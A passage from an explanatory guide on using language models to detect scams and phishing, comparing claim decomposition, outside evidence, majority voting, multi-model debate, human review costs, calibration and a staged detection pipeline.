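Allowing the answer "unknown" may reduce the spread of errors from one step to the next. Akhter and colleagues also labelled the parts with a small trained network. It was less accurate overall than Qwen, but it answered "unverified" for 35% of the parts, compared with 16% for Qwen. The final verdicts were about equally good with either set of labels. They conclude that an abstention does less damage than a confident mistake. However, the small network recognised only 4% of the false parts, and the final results based on its labels varied widely between runs. If a fraud detector abstained that often, someone would have to investigate the unknowns.

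The way a model splits the text can cause errors too. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes statements that the model failed to split properly and then accepted because the evidence supported one part. *QuanTemp* (2024), a test of claims about numbers, found that splitting helped overall, but that splitting a claim too finely or not finely enough led to wrong verdicts. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that the smallest possible parts did not always suit the model checking them.

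A splitting step can also add claims that were not in the original. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends checking every part against the source text and removing any that the text does not support. For Rosa's email, this would remove an invented part such as "Rosa threatens members who do not pay".

Even when a model judges each part of a claim correctly, it needs a suitable rule for combining the answers. A fraudulent invoice may give the right supplier, amount and order number, with only the bank account changed. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how the supported parts of a claim can outweigh a contradicted one when a model judges the claim in a single pass. It instead proposes rejecting the claim if any part is false, answering "not enough information" if any part is unknown, and accepting the claim only if every part has support. This rule would catch the invoice, provided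 the model had the supplier's real account details.

The same strictness can cause false alarms. *DecMetrics* (2025) reports that splitting slightly lowered fact-checking performance, and attributes this to a rule that required support for every part, including minor details that were hard to verify. A filter that treated every unverified detail as suspicious would hold back Rosa's email because it could not confirm that choir practice was on Saturday. Weights like DECOR's can help by limiting the strict rule to the facts that decide whether someone loses money.

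### When steps are worth the cost

Judging in steps takes more time and money. TRACE generated an average of 251 tokens of reasoning per turn on harmless conversations and 521 on attacks, while a bare label needs only one or two. At 251 tokens per message, a filter checking a million messages a day would generate about 250 million extra tokens daily. Reasoning at this length may be too slow for a live phone call and too expensive for ordinary email, but reasonable for the few messages that a cheaper classifier flags as suspicious.

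*MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting each claim into facts made fact-checking two to four times slower and more expensive, with almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy and mixed results for specialised models. It recommended leaving out the splitting until it brings a clear gain.

The evidence suggests that steps are most likely to help when a message combines true and false claims, when the system has records to check each claim against, and when the model can answer the smaller questions more reliably than the large one. They are less likely to help with a short text that contains little information, because asking more questions does not supply the missing facts. Most of the comparisons between steps and plain questions used GPT-4, GPT-4o or small models. Newer models often reason privately before they answer, so written steps may improve their accuracy less, although the steps still leave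 a record for an auditor.

Like any other explanation a model gives, the recorded answers may not reflect how it reached its verdict, so a developer should ask the smaller questions in separate requests where possible and have software apply the rule. The answers then determine the verdict, even if it remains unclear why the model gave them.

To find out whether a procedure is worth keeping, a developer can run four versions on the same labelled messages with the same model:

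1. A plain request for a score from 0 to 100.
2. The full procedure.
3. The full procedure with one step removed, repeated for each step.
4. The full procedure with the intermediate answers corrected by people.

The fourth version shows where the errors come from. If correcting the intent summaries raises accuracy from 83% to 90%, the developer should work on the summaries. If accuracy barely changes, the problem is in the final judgement or the rule.

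## Adding outside evidence, other judges and human review

Dividing a judgement into steps cannot help when the deciding fact is missing from the message. Suppose a thief takes over Rosa's mailbox and sends the choir a copy of her email with a different account number. The text doesn't show which account belongs to the choir, so a model given only the text will nearly always label both emails the same way and get one wrong.

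Software can look up some missing facts, such as a domain's registration date or whether a sender has written before. A person can find out others by phoning Rosa. A second model that reads the same email cannot supply these facts, but it may catch a mistake in the first model's reading.

### Past emails and domain reputation

*User-Centric Phishing Detection* (Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar, January 2026) tested whether outside evidence reduces false alarms. The test used 250 phishing emails and 250 honest ones from volunteers' mailboxes. For each email, software added to the prompt the five most similar honest emails from the user's past mail, along with VirusTotal reports on the sender's domain and any links. VirusTotal is a service that combines the results of about 75 security scanners.

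| Model | Honest emails flagged: email alone | With added evidence | Phishing caught: email alone | With added evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 12% | 4% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22% | 6% | 100% | 98% |
| Mistral Saba | 36% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40% | 32% | 100% | 100% |

Llama 4 Scout wrongly flagged 30 honest emails without the evidence and 10 with it. If only 1% of emails were phishing, the evidence would raise its precision from about 8% to 20%, but four in five warnings would still be wrong. Gemma 2 9B, the smallest model, gained much less than the others.

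Al Barwani and colleagues always added the past emails and the reputation reports together, so it is unclear which helped. The test also favoured the use of past mail, because the honest emails came from the same mailboxes as the retrieved ones, while the phishing came from public collections and security feeds and probably looked nothing like the users' normal mail. A thief who writes from Rosa's own mailbox would match her past emails very well. A developer should therefore test with phishing that imitates the user's real contacts, and have software compare specific details such as account numbers.

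### Why a list of link ratings did not help

Outside evidence can also make verdicts worse, as it did when Topcuoglu and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo safety ratings for links. Their software expanded shortened links, then treated the 10,000 most popular domains as likely safe and turned ScamAdviser's scores for the rest into phrases such as "Very Likely Unsafe".

Such a list might not help for several reasons. Many scams contain no link, and a scammer can put a fake form on a popular service such as Google Docs. A new scam site may not have a bad rating yet. The prompt also included no guidance on safe or missing ratings.

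A better prompt would define each result and distinguish "no record" from "safe". It would also relate the rating to what the sender claims. A link to a reputable survey site is harmless in most emails but suspicious in one that claims to come from a bank and asks for a password.

Some systems let the model look for evidence itself. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) describes an agent that investigates suspicious web pages with five tools, including web search. For comparison, the researchers gave a model the page's text and a screenshot in a single prompt. That model was usually right when it flagged a page, but it missed many phishing pages.

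### Majority voting

Another approach is to ask several models and use the most common verdict. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, like a single judge. The table also shows a case in between, where every judge gets the same 10% of messages wrong and errors on the rest are independent. Each judge is still 80% accurate overall.

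| Number of judges | Independent errors | 10% of messages fool every judge | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 80% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% | 80% |

In the middle case, accuracy cannot exceed 90%, however many judges vote. Messages that lack the deciding fact could cause this limit, because every judge would have to guess and they might all guess the same way.

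Real models share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes, and that adding judges beyond five barely helped. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote cannot identify which one. Similarly, in scam detection, no combination of models tested by Topcuoglu and colleagues beat the best single model with the plain prompt.

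### Voting with different evidence

Judges that see different evidence are less likely to share errors, but voting can still perform badly. *CLASP* (Trad and Chehab, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Flash to check 2,126 websites, about half of them phishing. One agent saw the web address, another a screenshot and another the page's HTML code. The paper compared a majority vote with running the agents in that order and stopping as soon as one flagged the site. The false positive rates below follow from the paper's published precision and recall.

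| Method | Phishing caught | Honest sites flagged | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address only | 72% | 12.5% | 79.9% | $0.02 |
| Screenshot only | 46% | 5.5% | 71.2% | $0.04 |
| Code only | 48% | 1.5% | 74.5% | $4.70 |
| Majority vote | 56% | 1.8% | 78.2% | $4.75 |
| In sequence | 85% | 17.7% | 83.4% | $3.18 |

The vote was less accurate than the address agent alone because the other two agents each missed more than half of the phishing sites and could outvote it. Trad and Chehab recommend the sequence, which was the most accurate and cost less than voting.

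That recommendation depends on how many of the sites are phishing. If 1% were, about 24% of the vote's warnings would be correct, compared with 5% of the sequence's. The sequence would also save less money, because honest sites have to pass all three checks and at least 82% of them would reach the expensive code check. This would raise its cost to about $3.90 per 1,000 sites. The main trade-off is that the vote misses more phishing, while the sequence raises more false alarms.

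### Scam Shield

In *Scam Shield* (Chang, Sarkar and colleagues, November 2025), four conventional classifiers, such as a random forest (which combines many decision trees), vote on whether a message is a scam. If all four agree, the system accepts their verdict. Otherwise, it sends the message to a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on 20,000 scam and honest messages. The test included scams that a language model had reworded to sound neutral and professional.

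| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with examples in the prompt | 59% | 51% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 87% | 89% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned Llama with voting | 90% | 95% | 85% |

Fine-tuning accounts for 28 of the 31 points gained and voting for only three. When the voters disagree on a message, the fine-tuned model decides, just as it would without voting. The three points from voting must therefore come almost entirely from messages on which all four voters agreed and were right more often than Llama.

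The best of the four conventional classifiers reached 86% by itself, only a point below the fine-tuned model. The training data also included scams reworded by a language model, so all the systems may do worse on scams disguised in other ways. Recall ranged from 98% for fake loans to 73% for romance scams, which often contain no request for money at first.

Voting also cut the average time per message on a laptop from 1.91 to 0.83 seconds. If the four classifiers take almost no time, this implies that about 43% of messages went on to Llama.

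### Debate between models

In a debate, models argue for different verdicts or comment on one another's answers before a judge decides. The aim is to expose weak arguments that a single model would accept.

In *PhishDebate* (Li, Manickam and colleagues, 2025), four agents examined a website's address, code, visible text and use of brand names. A moderator decided whether they agreed. If they disagreed, the agents read one another's answers and tried again, and a judge gave the final verdict. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini on 500 phishing and 500 honest websites.

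| Method | Accuracy | Phishing caught | Honest sites counted as errors | Time per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 67.0% | 97.4% | 63% | 4.7 seconds |
| Step-by-step prompt | 90.7% | 93.4% | 12% | 10.5 seconds |
| Debate | 93.9% | 98.0% | 10% | 37.5 seconds |

Most of the improvement over the single prompt came from step-by-step reasoning, which took less than a third as long as the debate. The remaining gap of 3.2 points depends on how "uncertain" answers are scored. With the step-by-step prompt, the model answered "uncertain" for 50 websites, which Li and colleagues counted as errors. It mislabeled 43 of the other 950, while the debate mislabeled 61 of 1,000. If people had reviewed the 50 uncertain sites, the step-by-step prompt might have done better than the debate.

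The debate also had more evidence than the single models, because one of its agents saw the page's code and the single models did not. The researchers did not test running the step-by-step prompt three times and taking a vote, which would have taken no longer than the debate.

In *Debate-Driven Multi-Agent LLMs for Phishing Email Detection* (Nguyen, Childress and Yin, 2025), one model argued that an email was phishing and another argued that it was honest, and a judge chose between them after two rounds. Accuracy across five email collections was 98.0% to 98.8% when GPT-4 played every role, and 98.7% to 99.4% when Llama 2 argued that the email was honest. The researchers did not test a model working alone, so these scores do not show that debate helped. Single models have also done well on public phishing emails.

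Newer models have gained little from debate. In *Beyond Risk Cues*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,324 YouTube videos, about a third of them scams. When each model argued both sides before judging, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 87.0% and Claude Opus 5.5's from 89.3% to 88.8%.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL 8B, to debate and judge. Software checked that each quotation came from the video, but the judge still had to decide whether the quotation supported the argument. The last column covers 543 honest videos with suspicious features, such as promises of rewards.

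| Version of Qwen3-VL 8B | Accuracy | Suspicious-looking honest videos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 82.3% | 34.8% |
| Trained on labelled videos | 92.7% | 7.6% |
| Trained on debates, judging without one | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| Trained on debates, judging with one | 93.4% | 4.4% |

Training on labelled videos produced most of the gain. Holding a debate for each video barely changed accuracy, but it cut false alarms on the suspicious-looking videos from about 33 to 24. The full system missed about nine more scams than the version trained only on labelled videos.

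A system that uses debate needs to show the judge both sides. Another small model, GLM-4.1V, abandoned 58% of its correct verdicts after seeing a single misleading argument, but 10% when it also saw the opposing argument and both sides' replies.

### Debate at equal cost

None of these fraud studies compared debate with a single model using the same amount of computation. The nearest comparison is in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), which tested 23 small models on general reasoning, with tasks such as school maths and general knowledge. Three copies of a model debated each question for three rounds, producing nine answers. For comparison, the same model answered each question nine times independently, and the researchers took a majority vote.

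On common-sense questions, a single answer was right 72.6% of the time, debate 78.3% and voting 80.6%. On the other three tasks with automatic scoring, debate and voting were about equal. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the agents had to read one another's answers. Most of the benefit of debate came from the first exchange.

Debate can also spread errors. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a small model, Ministral 3 8B, solved 24.7% of a set of hard maths problems in one attempt and 48.3% when it reviewed its own work, but only 20.7% when copies of it debated.

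A debate is more useful when one side can check the other's claims. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026), models looked for errors in tables of data. Debate reached an F1 of 0.465, compared with 0.176 for a vote of five independent answers, because a critic checked each suspected error against the table. The debate used more than twice as many tokens as the vote. A critic with access to the choir's payment records might help in the same way with Rosa's email, though two models arguing about her tone probably would not.

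### When to ask a person

A classifier can abstain, which means giving no verdict and referring the message to a person. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the message is to be fraudulent, how much harm a missed fraud or a false alarm would do, and how much effort a review takes.

Suppose a missed fraud costs a company £500 on average, a false alarm costs £10 and a review costs £2 of an employee's time. If *p* is the probability that a message is fraudulent, and the reviewer is always right, the expected costs are:

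- letting the message through: *p* × £500
- blocking it: (1 − *p*) × £10
- referring it: £2

Referral is cheaper than letting the message through when *p* is above 2/500, or 0.4%, and cheaper than blocking it when *p* is below 1 − 2/10, or 80%. The company should therefore refer messages between these two thresholds, let through those below the lower one and block those above the upper one.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss 10% of frauds and wrongly block 5% of honest messages, the cost of referral becomes £2 + *p* × £50 + (1 − *p*) × £0.50, and the best choice changes for some messages.

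| Probability of fraud | Let through | Block | Refer: perfect reviewer | Refer: imperfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | £1.00 | £9.98 | £2.00 | £2.60 |
| 5% | £25.00 | £9.50 | £2.00 | £4.98 |
| 50% | £250.00 | £5.00 | £2.00 | £27.25 |
| 95% | £475.00 | £0.50 | £2.00 | £49.53 |

If reviewers miss one fraud in ten, the company should refer only messages with a fraud probability between about 0.6% and 13%. Above that range, blocking is cheaper because the frauds reviewers miss cost more than the legitimate messages blocked by mistake. A developer who assumes perfect reviewers would send them many messages that the software should block.

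The harm from each kind of error varies by message. A false alarm about Rosa's email does more harm if the review finishes after the bus company's deadline, and a missed fraud does more harm if the email asks for £50,000. The reviewer also needs a way to find the missing fact, such as a phone number from the choir's records, because someone who can only reread the email is in much the same position as the model.

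A model's "uncertain" label does not reflect these costs. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, a GPT model called 0.95% of phishing websites safe and flagged 2.88% of honest ones as phishing, but it answered "uncertain" for 22.22% of the honest websites. If 1% of 100,000 websites were phishing and every "uncertain" case went to human review, reviewers would receive about 22,000 honest sites and at most 52 phishing sites. At £2 per review, each phishing site they found would cost nearly £850.

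### Whether confidence scores are accurate enough

The cost calculation works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. One common measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

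Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025), in *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, measured the average gap between models' confidence and their accuracy on five email collections. The gap was 3.0 percentage points for GPT-4, 3.4 for Llama 3 8B and 4.3 for DeBERTa, a smaller fine-tuned model.

These figures describe confidence scores that the researchers had adjusted using labelled emails, not the models' original scores. The adjustment, called temperature scaling, makes all the scores more or less extreme by the same factor. A developer who prompts a model for a confidence score and uses it unadjusted should not expect the same accuracy.

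A model can also have a low average calibration error and still be very overconfident on difficult messages. Suppose it judges 900 easy emails with 99% confidence and gets 98% right, and judges 100 difficult ones with 70% confidence and gets only 50% right. Its expected calibration error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.029, about the same as GPT-4's. But it is no better than a coin toss on the difficult emails, where the decision to refer matters most. An average error of about three percentage points is also much larger than the 0.4% threshold in the example above.

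The probability of fraud also depends on the base rate. Suppose a score of 90% is accurate when half of all messages are fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 9 to 1. If only 1% of messages are fraudulent, the odds fall to 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, and the probability is about 8%. The company in the example would then refer the message instead of blocking it.

Models can also be confident and wrong. In one *PhishDebate* example, the agent that read the visible text of a phishing site was 99% confident that the site was not phishing, because the page showed only an ordinary error message. After reading the other agents' comments on the web address, it switched to "likely phishing" with 85% confidence.

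The evidence supports using adjusted scores to rank messages for review, but not treating a stated 99% as a real probability. A developer can check the ranking by measuring the error rate among recent messages that the system would decide automatically, with the results weighted to the expected base rate.

### A staged design

A developer can combine these methods so that most messages need only a cheap check:

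1. A single-pass classifier scores every message. Software lets through those with very low scores and blocks those with very high ones.
2. For the remaining messages, software retrieves past emails, domain records and known account details, and a stronger model judges the message with this evidence.
3. If the result is still unclear, a person contacts the supposed sender through a known number or address.

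The table gives an invented example with 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are scams.

| Stage | Scams blocked | Scams let through | Honest messages blocked | Honest messages let through | Sent onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass check | 600 | 50 | 50 | 89,100 | 10,200 |
| Check with evidence | 250 | 20 | 30 | 9,300 | 600 |
| Human review | 72 | 8 | 10 | 510 | 0 |
| Total | 922 | 78 | 90 | 98,910 | |

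The system catches 92% of the scams, and 91% of the messages it blocks are scams. People review only 600 messages, which costs £1,200 at £2 each. But the one-pass check let through 50 of the 78 missed scams, so no improvement to the later stages could catch them. To find such misses, the company has to review a random sample of the messages that the one-pass check lets through.

A fixed rule can reduce the damage from confident mistakes. For example, software could send every request to change payment details to the second stage, whatever its score. This would catch some calm, friendly invoice frauds that the one-pass check scores as safe, but it would also delay genuine requests.

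Other scams would still get through. A phishing email whose sender and link use the same newly registered domain may receive a low score if the prompt tells the model to treat matching domains as a sign of honesty. A stranger who chats about tennis for two weeks has not yet asked for anything that would trigger a check. A thief using a real supplier's mailbox can pass the comparison with past emails, especially if he asks for something the supplier often requests. The stronger model may also make the same mistakes as the first. A reviewer who replies to the suspicious email instead of phoning the supplier will get an answer from the thief.
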